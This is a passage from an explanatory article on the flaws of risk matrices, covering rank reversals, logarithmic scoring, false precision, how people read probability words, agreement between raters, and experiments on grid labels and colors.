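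The result also depends on how the matrix is colored. Cox's four-by-four scheme would order the colors correctly in the 0.75 case, because it colors each cell by the smaller of its two band numbers, and when two values have a fixed sum, their product rises with the smaller one.

Users seldom know how likelihood and severity are correlated across the risks they are rating. Rozell thinks negative correlation is common in terrorism assessments, but that analysts are unlikely to know the correlation because their estimates are so uncertain. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation in many, if not most, settings where people use matrices, since good risk management makes severe events rarer. Eight to Late quotes Cox's suggestion that, where data are plentiful, users estimate how likelihood and severity vary together and then design the matrix around that pattern.

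### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data. They chose infections from tainted blood because estimates existed of how often each one occurs and because they expected the dangerous ones to be rare. They took frequencies for 12 infections from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996. The frequencies ranged from less than one in a million for HTLV, a virus that can cause leukemia, to 90% for the Epstein-Barr virus. They used criteria from Britain's National Health Service to give each infection a severity of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, then placed it on a grid with four colors and mostly tenfold bands.

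The data met Cox's condition, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity, but the matrix produced no rank reversals. The Epstein-Barr virus was rated yellow, with a calculated risk of 90, while the green infections had risks between 0.003 and 3. The matrix did compress the range within green, where risks differed by a factor of 1,000.

None of the 12 infections had a frequency in the middle of the range, so the researchers then looked for a reversal there. They fitted a curve to the data and used the limits of its 95% prediction interval to generate four more points. Two of these were yellow, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5. Both got a worse color than the TT virus, a common and mild infection that was green even though its risk was 10 on the fitted curve and 3 in the original data.

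They conclude that Cox's concern is valid but that its practical scope was limited in this case. They would keep the matrix to start discussion and to inform decisions, but not to determine them. That seems fair, and the evidence for harm is weaker than the word "validated" in their abstract suggests. The reversal needed points that nobody had observed, and a green risk larger than two yellow ones is an error but doesn't make the ranking worse than chance. However, 12 infections with severities rounded to powers of ten can't show that reversals are rare elsewhere. The researchers also point out that blood services had already reduced the worst risks, which left the upper part of the grid empty.

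### Counting up or counting down

The direction in which a matrix numbers its bands can also change the ranking. On an ascending scale, 5 is the worst band and a high product is bad. On a descending scale, 1 is the worst band and a low product is bad. It looks like a matter of taste, but the four test risks come out in a different order:

| Risk | Ascending score | Rank | Descending score | Rank | Rank by expected loss |
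|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 (tie) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 (tie) | 2 |
| B | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 (tie) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 (tie) | 4 |
| C | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 3 |

C moves from last place to second, though neither the risk nor the bands have changed. A little algebra shows why. With five bands, the descending score is

(6 − likelihood) × (6 − severity) = 36 − 6 × (likelihood + severity) + likelihood × severity.

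If two risks have band numbers with the same sum, their descending scores differ only in the last term, which is the ascending score. The risk with the larger product is therefore worse on the ascending scale and milder on the descending scale. Among such risks, the ascending scale rates those that are middling on both axes as worse than those that are extreme on one, and the descending scale reverses that order. For example, C, with bands 1 and 5, is milder than a risk with bands 3 and 3 on the ascending scale but worse on the descending scale.

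Thomas and colleagues found the same effect in the drilling example. With ascending scores, severe loss of drilling fluid gets 20 points, a well-control problem 15 and a blowout 12. With descending scores, where a lower number means a higher risk, they get 6, 8 and 5, so the blowout moves from last to first. The paper's midpoints for the losses give expected losses of $1.2 million for the fluid loss, $1.25 million for the well-control problem and $2.5 million for the blowout. The descending scale therefore ranks the blowout correctly but puts the other two in the wrong order, although their expected losses differ by only $50,000.

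Both ascending and descending scores are in use. Thomas and colleagues started with 527 search results from a petroleum-engineering database, discarded everything published before 2000, and kept only papers that both promoted matrices and demonstrated one. Removing papers with duplicate examples left 30. Five of these used descending scores. According to JPT, the rest used ascending scores, but the paper's appendix lists 24 as ascending and leaves one unmarked. Because all 30 papers promote matrices, they show that advocates of the method use both kinds of scoring, but not how common each is in the industry.

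According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold asked whether such a technique would withstand scrutiny in a court of law. A company that always counts in one direction will never see its rankings flip, but it would still have trouble explaining why it chose that direction, because there is no theoretical reason to prefer either.

### Moving the borders

Moving the borders between bands can also change the order of the risks. On the invented matrix, raising the top likelihood border from 50% to 60% would turn D amber, and lowering it to 40% would turn A red.

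The drilling example was sensitive to the probability limits even with ascending scores, as the change from a multiple of 2.15 to 2.25 showed. Thomas and colleagues found larger swings when they used descending scores and varied the loss limits. They built the loss bands in the same way, starting from $100,000:

| Multiple | Severe fluid loss | Well control | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | First (tie) | First (tie) | Last |
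| 3.2 | Last | First | Second |
| 3.4 | Second | Last | First |

The blowout goes from last to first as the multiple rises from 3.0 to 3.4, even though the well and the estimates of what might happen in it stay the same. Real matrices differ by much more. In the papers that gave numerical limits, the third likelihood band ranged from 0.9% to 18% of the whole scale.

The lie factor, which compares the change in a quantity with the change in its score, helps explain why the borders matter so much. In this example, a typical blowout costs four times as much as a well-control problem and is half as likely, so its expected loss is twice as large. On the ascending scale, the blowout scores 6 against 5 for loss, a ratio of 1.2, and 2 against 3 for probability, a ratio of about 0.67. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.8, so the larger risk gets the smaller score. Both axes understate the difference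 between the two events, but the loss axis understates it more. The positions of the borders determine the distortion on each axis, so small shifts in them can change which risk scores higher.

The paper is inconsistent about how far its lie factors represent the industry. It states that none of the 30 papers had enough quantitative information to calculate a lie factor, but then gives results for nine. The mechanism does not depend on those results.

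### What logarithmic scoring repairs

The natural response to rank reversal is to blame the arithmetic and have the matrix use logarithmic bands and add their numbers. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) argues for logarithmic axes, using a hypothetical example to show that they distinguish better between hazards whose sizes vary widely and, with a new scheme for assigning categories, make classification more straightforward.

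On logarithmic axes the curves of equal risk become straight lines, because

log(expected loss) = log(likelihood) + log(severity).

When every band covers the same ratio on both axes, these lines run diagonally through the corners of the cells. Cells on the same diagonal have the same sum and cover the same range of risk, so the designer can color the grid in diagonal stripes.

Suppose the four test risks go onto a grid with tenfold bands. Likelihoods of 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100% are numbered 1 to 3, and losses are numbered from 1 for $1 million to $10 million up to 4 for $1 billion to $10 billion. Adding the two numbers gives C a score of 1 + 4 = 5 and A, B and D a score of 3 + 1 = 4 each. The largest risk now ranks first, and the other three are tied, so there are no reversals.

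Adding the two band numbers also ranks the risks the same way whether 1 or 5 stands for the worst band. Switching between the two conventions means subtracting each band number from 6, so each new sum is 12 minus the old one. The risks stay in the same order, with low sums now meaning what high sums meant before.

The transfusion reversal also disappears when the six frequency bands and five severity levels are numbered from 1 and added. The TT virus has a sum of 7, and the two generated points that had a worse color each have a sum of 6. The reversal therefore came from the colors the researchers gave the cells, and the negative correlation did not make it inevitable.

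Logarithmic bands can also avoid the restriction that Cox's theorem imposes. The second lemma assumes that the bottom row reaches down to zero. If the lowest band starts at 0.1%, its risks can't approach zero, and an unlikely catastrophe can be red without breaking weak consistency. But a scale that must cover every risk needs a band for everything below 0.1%. That band reaches zero, so the second lemma applies again. The first lemma still applies to any logarithmic grid, because the diagonals slope downward just as the curves did.

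The tenfold grid still reverses some pairs of risks. A 1.1% chance of losing $11 million scores 2 + 2 = 4, and a 9% chance of losing $9 million scores 2 + 1 = 3. Their expected losses are $121,000 and $810,000, so the smaller risk gets the higher score. When a reversal happens, the larger risk can be at most ten times the smaller. Reversals should also be uncommon. If risks are spread evenly within their cells on the logarithmic scale, independently on each axis, two risks whose scores differ by one point have a 1/24 chance, or about 4%, of being in the wrong order.

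These limits hold only if both axes use the same ratio between bands. With fivefold likelihood bands and tenfold loss bands, a step up in likelihood multiplies the typical expected loss by 5, while a step up in loss multiplies it by 10. Moving four bands down in likelihood and four bands up in loss therefore leaves the sum of the band numbers unchanged but multiplies the typical expected loss by 16. A designer could correct for this by giving the loss bands more weight, but the matrix would lose some of the simplicity that makes people choose it.

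Negative correlation also still produces ties, since it tends to put risks along the same diagonals. Vatanpour and colleagues quote Levine's own judgment that matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" for such hazards.

Narrower bands would limit the errors further. The largest possible reversal equals the ratio that each band covers, so splitting every tenfold band in half on the logarithmic scale would reduce it from a factor of 10 to about 3.2.

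## False precision: exact ratings from uncertain judgments

Risks A to D each have an exact probability and an exact loss, so their misleading ratings came entirely from the matrix. Real estimates are uncertain, and putting them in a matrix can create false precision, where a rating looks more exact or certain than the evidence justifies.

### Scores without a unit

A score of 12 has no unit, and it is not twice a score of 6 in any useful sense. On the invented matrix, risks that score 6 have expected losses between $5,000 and $500,000 a year, and those that score 12 between $200,000 and $20 million. A risk that scores 12 can therefore be 4,000 times as large as one that scores 6, or less than half as large.

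Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), a guest post about aviation safety, finds such scores in guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority. The authority's example matrix multiplies likelihood by severity, which makes a remote chance of a hazardous event look exactly twice as risky as an improbable major one. It also gives 10 points to a frequent nuisance and 9 to an event that might cause serious injuries. Frequent nuisances could do more total harm than a possible injury, but the multiplication ranks them higher even if nobody has decided how many nuisances are as bad as one injury.

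In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers rate each way a product can fail from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. Only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 are possible, so the scale is coarser than it looks. A failure rated 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, while one rated 3, 5 and 5 gets 75. As Krisper points out, the severity scale combines annoyances, lost functions and safety failures, so a rare safety failure can get a lower priority than a common annoyance.

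Krisper also objects that good detection can greatly reduce the priority number without reducing the hazard. This objection is too strong for a factory inspection, because a faulty part that never leaves the factory can't hurt a customer. But improving the detection rank from 8 to 2 always divides the priority number by four, whatever share of the faulty parts the inspection catches.

Adding or averaging scores across a list of risks is no safer. The scores of A, B, C and D add up to 44 and average 11. Eliminating C would remove about 90% of the four risks' combined expected loss, but the total score would fall by only 11% and the average would rise to 13, as if the risks had become worse.

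### An uncertain estimate in one cell

D's likelihood of 55% is just above the border between bands 4 and 5. Suppose the team knows only that it is somewhere between 30% and 70%, with every value equally probable. Half of this range is in band 4, where D scores 12 and is amber, and the other half is in band 5, where it scores 15 and is red. If two teams each picked a value at random from the range, they would disagree about the color half the time.

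The loss may be uncertain as well. If it could be anywhere from $0.8 million to $1.6 million, independently of the likelihood, there is a one-in-four chance that it belongs in the lower loss band. D then has four possible scores:

| Likelihood band | Loss band | Score | Color | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15 | Red | 37.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | Amber | 37.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | Amber | 12.5% |
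| 4 | 2 | 8 | Amber | 12.5% |

A manager who reads only that D scored 15 learns none of this.

This uncertainty also lets assessors choose the result. An assessor who wants D to be amber can enter 49%, which is as defensible as 51%. Pickering (2010) warns in *Risk matrices* that matrices may encourage this reverse engineering.

A color can also stay the same while the risk behind it is very uncertain. C would be amber at any likelihood from 0.3% to 3%, even though its expected loss would range from $15 million to $150 million a year. A reader might take the stable color to mean the estimate is reliable.

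Krisper explains that sorting an estimate into a band replaces the assessor's range of uncertainty with the band's range. This can also make an estimate look less precise than it is. For example, a likelihood known from long records to be between 21% and 22% appears in the matrix as 20% to 50%. The same label can therefore overstate what people know about one risk and understate what they know about another.

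### What readers take probability words to mean

Many matrices define their likelihood bands in words, and many experts also give their estimates in words. The best evidence on how people read such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines its probability terms numerically. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%.

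Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms this way. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of which they had altered to balance the terms. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with it. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

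| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. Readings also varied widely. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%, though Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that the IPCC's authors meant a probability that low.

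The table of definitions helped only a little. For the four terms above, 13.5% of the ranges from volunteers who could consult it fell entirely within the IPCC's limits, compared with 6.1% from those who could not. Putting numbers in every sentence worked better, but even with the correct range in front of them, volunteers placed 41% of their best estimates outside the IPCC's limits, down from 53%.

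Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contain a double negative, such as the claim that it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". These sentences are hard to read, which could have inflated the errors for those two terms. But the researchers found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives are probably not the main cause of the errors.

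Budescu and other colleagues later found the same pattern in many countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that in all 25 samples, covering 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did so when they also saw the numbers.

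The IPCC's definitions contribute to the problem. Budescu reports that its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than people's everyday use of these phrases. He and other colleagues derived new limits from the everyday usage of American respondents and tested them on Australian and British respondents. About 40% of interpretations matched the new limits, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Some of this improvement must come from widening the extreme categories, since a wider range is easier to match.

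In climate reports, reading the terms as closer to 50% may lead people to underestimate the problem. In a list of mostly unlikely accidents, it would lead them to overestimate the risks. Suppose an expert describes a $50 million loss as "very unlikely" and means 4%. On the invented matrix, the loss scores 2 × 4 = 8, which is amber. An assessor who reads the phrase as 33%, like the median volunteer, would put the loss in likelihood band 4, where it scores 4 × 4 = 16, which is red.

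Longer descriptions do not necessarily solve the problem. Wolters Kluwer quotes two definitions of "improbable" from matrices. One covers events that are practically unrealistic, and the other covers events that "require a rare combination of factors", which describes many real accidents. Krisper gives an example from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. One exposure level covers situations that arise a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation that arises six times a year could arguably go in either. The choice can change a product's safety class, and moving from the strictest class to the one below can halve the development effort.

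### How far raters agree

If a matrix measured risk reliably, trained people with the same information would give similar ratings. In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo asked 44 analysts to rate six hazards in an airbag factory, including noise, tripping and being hit by a forklift truck. Using the same descriptions, pictures and videos, the analysts rated every hazard with four methods, two of which were simple matrices of likelihood and severity. Five months later, 39 of them repeated the ratings.

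The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Carvalho and Melo counted anything below 0.6 as low. For the final risk level, the alpha between different analysts was between 0 and 0.3, so even at best they disagreed about 70% as much as they would have with random ratings. Analysts also agreed poorly with their own earlier ratings, with an alpha between 0.2 and 0.6. Experience and expertise made no apparent difference.

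The choice of method mattered too. All four methods ended in a five-level scale, but they gave significantly different ratings to the same hazards.

Analysts agreed more on severity than on likelihood. With the two simple matrices, agreement on severity exceeded 80% for three of the six hazards, and the researchers suggest this was because the categories were clearly described. Alpha can be low even when most ratings match, because the disagreement expected by chance is also small when nearly everyone chooses the same category. The six hazards, all fairly ordinary for a factory, may have been too similar to test the matrices fairly. But that similarity doesn't explain why some analysts changed their own ratings when nothing about the factory had changed.

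Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, also found that different assessors could give the same hazard "vastly different ratings", in their case for hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. The scatter stayed high after lengthy reflection and learning. They attribute the disagreement to people's worldviews and beliefs, which assessors seldom acknowledge. If they are right, more training will not remove the disagreement, because it is about more than the meaning of the scale.

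Converting a score into a risk level does not remove disagreement among raters. *Reliability and agreement during the Rapid Entire Body Assessment* tested a method for scoring harmful working postures, which does not use a likelihood-severity matrix. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.36 for the score and 0.22 for the risk level derived from it. The margins of error overlap, so the drop may be due to chance, but grouping the scores into levels did not improve measured agreement.

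### Splitting one risk into ten

A rating also depends on how finely the team divides the risks on its list. A 9% yearly chance of losing $50 million is rated 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity, so it scores 12 and is amber. An analyst could instead split it into ten scenarios, only one of which can happen in a given year, each with a 0.9% chance of the same loss. Each scenario is rated 1 for likelihood and scores 4, so the list shows ten green risks instead of one amber one.

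The expected loss does not change, because probabilities of scenarios that exclude each other add up:

10 × 0.9% × $50 million = 9% × $50 million = $4.5 million a year.

Band numbers do not have this property. Dividing a probability by ten may lower its band by one, two or more, depending on where it starts, but never below the lowest band. Splitting the risk therefore makes it look smaller to someone who reads the colors, but someone who adds the scores of the ten scenarios gets 40, more than three times the original 12.

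The UK Ministry of Defence calls this accident splitting, and Cox's consistency rules make it even easier. On a matrix that follows those rules, the whole lowest likelihood band is green, so an analyst can turn any risk green by splitting it into enough scenarios that each one falls in that band.

This can happen unintentionally when a company asks each of its 100 similar sites to rate its own risks. If each site has a 0.5% yearly chance of a $50 million accident, every manager correctly reports a score of 4, which is green. For the company as a whole, the yearly chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39% if the sites are independent. That is a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 4, which scores 16 and is red. A director who sees 100 green marks would probably underestimate the company's risk.

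The right level of detail is hard to determine. Broad entries such as "fire" or "cyberattack" hide differences that matter for prevention, while narrow entries make each risk look negligible. Analysts can split risks to study their causes. They can then add them up again if each risk has a probability and a loss, but not if it has only a color.

### The same rating for different evidence

A medium rating can mean that a team measured a risk and found it moderate, or that nobody knew how large the risk was and the team chose something in the middle. The two cases can call for different responses.

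Suppose a company owns 100 identical machines, each of which could fail and cause a $5 million loss. In the first case, long records show that each machine has a 10% chance of failing in a year. In the second, the design is new and may contain a flaw that gives each machine a 20% chance of failing in a year. Without the flaw, the machines never fail. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the flaw exists, so its best estimate for each machine is also 10%. Both cases score 3 × 3 = 9 and are rated amber.

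The expected loss for all 100 machines is $50 million a year in both cases. The company should expect about ten failures in the first case, and either none or about twenty in the second. Suppose it could replace all the machines with safe ones for $40 million. If it must decide at once, replacing them is worth it in both cases, since the price is less than the expected loss. But a test that reveals whether the flaw exists would be worth up to $20 million in the second case, because half the time it would save the company from spending $40 million unnecessarily. The same test would be worthless in the first case, and the amber rating doesn't show this difference.

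The same ambiguity arises when AI developers assign a model a capability level as a precaution, before tests have settled what it can do.

Reporting the strength of the evidence separately can avoid the confusion. Budescu and colleagues recommend that authors explain why they are uncertain (for example, because of poor measurements, too little data or an incomplete understanding of the process) and whether further research could reduce the uncertainty. They also suggest giving the same term different ranges when the evidence differs, such as "likely (66%–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80%–90%)" for another.

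### Whether coarse labels are modest

Defenders of matrices can argue that exact numbers are more likely than ratings to convey false precision, since a probability of 14.3% suggests careful measurement in a way that "medium" does not. Budescu notes that most people avoid exact numbers because they can imply false precision. The IPCC used words for similar reasons. Budescu and colleagues explain that vague terms can accommodate disagreement among experts and signal that no single value sums up the uncertainty.

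The defense holds when the band is at least as wide as the uncertainty and people treat it only as a band. If a team can say only that a likelihood is between 5% and 20%, reporting that range is accurate, but reporting 12% would overstate how precisely the team knows the likelihood.

It fails for D, whose likelihood could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. That range covers parts of two bands, so the team doesn't know enough to assign either one. It also fails once someone multiplies the ranks, because, as Pickering observes, multiplication implies a quantitative basis. If a team defends a 4 as a rough impression, it can't easily justify spending money on a risk scored 16 before one scored 15.

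A vague label can also add uncertainty that was not in the evidence. Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers' interpretations of the IPCC's terms often vary more than the opinions of the scientists who wrote them.

Numerical ranges can express as much caution as words without this drawback. Volunteers in the 2009 experiment noticed how precise the statement was meant to be and interpreted it accordingly. Those who saw the IPCC's full ranges thought that "very likely" covered about 23 percentage points, while those who saw narrower ranges thought it covered about 11.

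## How readers respond to grids and colors

Supporters of risk matrices say readers can take in a grid at a glance. *Heat maps enhance risk management and decision-making* (2025), a resource from the accountants' professional body AICPA & CIMA, recommends heat maps because their layout makes it easier to identify the risks that need immediate attention. Researchers can test such claims by showing people the same risks in different formats and comparing how many questions they answer correctly.

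### A grid against a short text

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with UK adults. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

In the first experiment, 1,426 participants compared hypothetical flood risks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the top right, or a short text stating each risk's likelihood and impact. All four used the likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register. The researchers explained in the instructions that each step up either scale meant a fivefold increase.

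The main test had 18 questions that required people to use this fact. Six asked how many times more likely or more harmful one risk was than another. Six asked which of two risks had fallen further in likelihood or impact after flood-prevention work. The last six asked participants to choose which of two risks to reduce. Guessing every answer would give an average score of 5, because the first six questions had six options each and the other twelve had three.

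| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix with growing cells | 7.75 |
| Short text | 7.21 |

Readers did not score significantly higher with the standard matrix than with the text. They did with the matrix with growing cells (p = 0.038), but only by about half a point, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three matrices with the text. In every format, the average score was less than three points above guessing.

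Participants did much better when they only had to read off a risk's position. On eight basic questions, such as how likely risk A was, they averaged 6.80 with the standard matrix and 6.48 with the text. Most people could therefore find a risk on the grid, but they had trouble interpreting the distance between two risks.

In three more questions, participants chose between lowering a flood's likelihood by one level and lowering its impact by one level, at the same cost. Both options divide the expected loss by about five. Participants chose to lower the impact in about 55% of cases, and the format made no significant difference.

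### Labels that show the size of a step

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested the numbers on the axes. About half the participants saw levels labeled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The others saw geometric labels, 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, in which each number is five times the one before. The researchers also varied the format and the position of the key, which explained the levels either in a separate list or directly on the axes (or, for the text, within the sentences). The average scores, again out of 18, were:

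| Labels | Key | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Geometric labels raised the average from 7.61 to 10.39, a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. The shape of the cells made little difference. The average was 9.11 for the standard matrix and 9.28 for the one with growing cells.

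Suppose flood defenses lower risk A's likelihood from level 5 to level 4, and risk B's from level 3 to level 1. With labels from 1 to 5, B seems to have fallen further, by two points rather than one. With geometric labels, A falls from 625 to 125, a drop of 500, and B falls from 25 to 1, a drop of 24. People with the ordinary labels had also read that each step was fivefold, but they had to remember this and convert the labels themselves. Larger cells may remind readers that the steps grow, but they don't show by how much.

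Even scientists find such conversions hard. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for linear graphs.

Geometric labels make some of the questions much easier, because a reader can divide 125 by 5 to find how many times more likely one risk is than another. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without these questions. The effect size (Cohen's *f*, for which 0.1 is small and 0.4 is large) fell only from 0.41 to 0.34, so the labels also helped people compare reductions.

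They would also make it safer to multiply the two axis values, because ranking risks by the product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of their band numbers on a logarithmic grid.

But the labels are only as accurate as the steps they describe. The experimenters could define each impact level as five times worse than the last, but a real scale from "limited" to "catastrophic" may not increase by a constant factor. The likelihood bands of the invented matrix don't either. Sutherland and colleagues accept that a label such as 625 could make a rough assessment look more precise than it is, though they consider the ambiguity of words a greater danger.

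In *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet about this research, Sutherland and Protopopescu promote a matrix that combines geometric labels with growing cells. People who used it answered 11 of the 18 questions correctly, compared with 7 for the standard matrix. According to the leaflet, the UK's 2020 National Risk Register adopted this shape, but the shape contributed little to the improvement. Changing only the labels raised the standard matrix's score from 7.60 to 10.32, and adding growing cells and a built-in key raised it to 11.05. The 2026 register still rates its risks from 1 to 5.

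### Where the matrix helped

The grid compared more favorably with text in the second experiment than in the first. When the researchers added six basic questions to the 18 harder ones, scores averaged 13.99 out of 24 with the standard matrix and 14.26 with the growing-cell matrix, against 12.90 with text.

Much of this advantage comes from one version of the text, which averaged 12.37. It built the key into the sentences, so they were longer and readers no longer saw the full range of levels. Text with a separate key averaged 13.41, less than half a point below the matrices with a separate key. On the harder questions, text with geometric labels and a separate key scored slightly higher than either matrix with the same labels and key. A clear sentence can therefore do about as well as a grid when there are only one or two risks to compare.

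Real matrices usually show many more risks than those in the experiments, and a grid should be most useful when there are many risks to compare. Finding the worst of the National Risk Register's 95 risks would probably take much longer in a list of sentences than on a grid. The experiments did not test this, so they may understate the matrix's advantage.

The experiments also can't show how well experienced users read a matrix. Only 32 of the 1,273 participants in the second experiment used matrices often. Geometric labels still raised the average score from 7.88 to 9.92 among the 369 who had any experience. Participants earned £1.40 or £2.20 for a survey that typically took more than 20 minutes, and the floods were imaginary, so they had little reason to concentrate. This may have lowered the scores, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between the labels, because participants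 were assigned to them at random.

Readers' preferences are a poor guide to which format they understand best. Overall, 42% of participants preferred the ordinary labels and 35% preferred the geometric ones, although the geometric ones worked much better. Among those who had just used the geometric labels, 40% preferred each kind, so people seem to get used to the unfamiliar numbers quickly.

### Crossing a color line

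In *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?*, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) tested whether people value a reduction in risk more when it changes the risk's color. They call this the boundary-crossing effect.

The invented matrix shows how expensive such a preference could be. Suppose a company has $60,000, enough for only one of these measures:

| Measure | Score and color before | Score and color after | Expected loss avoided per year |
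|---|---|---|---|
| Lower D's likelihood from 55% to 49% | 15, red | 12, amber | $72,000 |
| Lower A's likelihood from 45% to 15% | 12, amber | 9, amber | $2.7M |
| Lower C's likelihood from 0.9% to 0.45% | 5, amber | 5, amber | $22.5M |

The measures for D and A each lower the score by three points, but only D's measure removes a red mark. A manager who wants fewer red risks will choose D and give up a reduction 37.5 times as large. The best measure, halving the likelihood of C, doesn't change the grid because of range compression. The boundary-crossing effect is a separate problem, because it would draw people to D even when they can see that A's score falls by just as much.

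Proto and colleagues ran two randomized studies to test whether color boundaries affect how people choose between risk reductions. They made participants choose between ways of reducing risk and measured how much people would pay for a reduction. They tested two color schemes, one with a single color in each cell and one with cells split between colors. People tended to favor reductions that crossed a color boundary, even when these were not the better option. Sutherland and Protopopescu point out that the bias was most common among highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices.

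The leaflet presents the bias as established and advises against color whenever the aim is to inform, but the published conclusion is more careful. *Color and Risk Evaluation*, a blog post on quality management, quotes Proto and colleagues as calling the evidence "preliminary" and reporting that the effect did not appear consistently across levels of impact. They suggest that removing color might be worthwhile where the goal is unbiased information, pending studies that replicate the result. The blogger responded by considering removing much of the color from work instructions and templates, which may be premature on this evidence.

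Preferring a change of color can be rational. If red risks require a senior manager's approval, moving D to amber saves work for the people responsible for it. Proto and colleagues think color may suit matrices that show when people must act, because those matrices are meant to persuade. But the company in the example would still lose far more by neglecting A.

### Numerate readers and the meaning of a color

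Fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and reasoning, offers one explanation for why people who are good with numbers are more easily swayed by color. It holds that people, including experts, often base decisions on the gist of information rather than its exact details. A change "from red to amber" is a simple gist, so even someone who could calculate the expected loss may rely on it.

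Research on the wording of choices has found a similar result. In *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, 67% of respondents chose a certain deal over a risky one when the outcomes were described as jobs gained, but 59% chose the risky deal when they were described as jobs lost. More numerate respondents were more likely to choose the majority option in each case, so the wording affected them more.

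*Examining the Impact of a Novel Blood Glucose Monitor*, by contrast, suggests that color can help readers. In the study, 103 people with diabetes looked at readings with and without color. Those with the lowest numeracy were more likely to act on high readings shown in color, but the most numerate were not. The two findings may be compatible, because color on the monitor shows patients that a number is too high, which the less numerate may not know. On a matrix, a cell's position already shows how serious the risk is, and color adds a boundary that readers may take too seriously.

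Neither result depends on red having a special effect on judgment, for which the evidence is mixed. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of color experiments, includes a group of 50 entries on whether seeing red before a test makes people perform worse. Of these, 28 showed no effect and 7 were mixed.

### Light and dark bands

The shade of a color can matter even when readers have numerical probabilities. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) reports three online experiments with 96, 60 and 60 participants. Participants saw maps with bands showing the probability that a wildfire would burn each area, and decided whether to evacuate a house. A legend gave each band's probability range, and good decisions earned bonuses.

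In the first experiment, the maps used either darker or lighter shades for higher risks. When the bands had no border lines, people evacuated in 57% of cases if the low-risk bands were light and in 63% if they were dark. Border lines almost eliminated this difference, which suggested that people might have had trouble telling the light bands apart.

Matzen therefore alternated light and dark bands in the second experiment, so that adjacent bands were easy to distinguish. People were still more likely to evacuate when a band was dark. On maps with six bands, the difference was significant for every band except the one from 55% to 70%. In the third experiment, dark background maps weakened the effect but did not remove it.

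Many risk matrices use pale yellow between stronger greens and reds, and these experiments give designers reason to worry that readers will underestimate the risk in the pale cells. Printing the probability beside the color may not prevent this, since Matzen's participants had the numbers in the legend. However, the experiments used wildfire maps and the participants' own homes were not at risk, so the results may not apply to risk matrices in real use.

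### Tests with professionals

Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, asked healthcare professionals to assess the same scenarios with a traditional matrix and with a graphical one that let them draw a range of likelihoods and impacts to show their uncertainty. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probability. Because the participants were producing ratings rather than reading them, the study can't show which format a manager would understand better.

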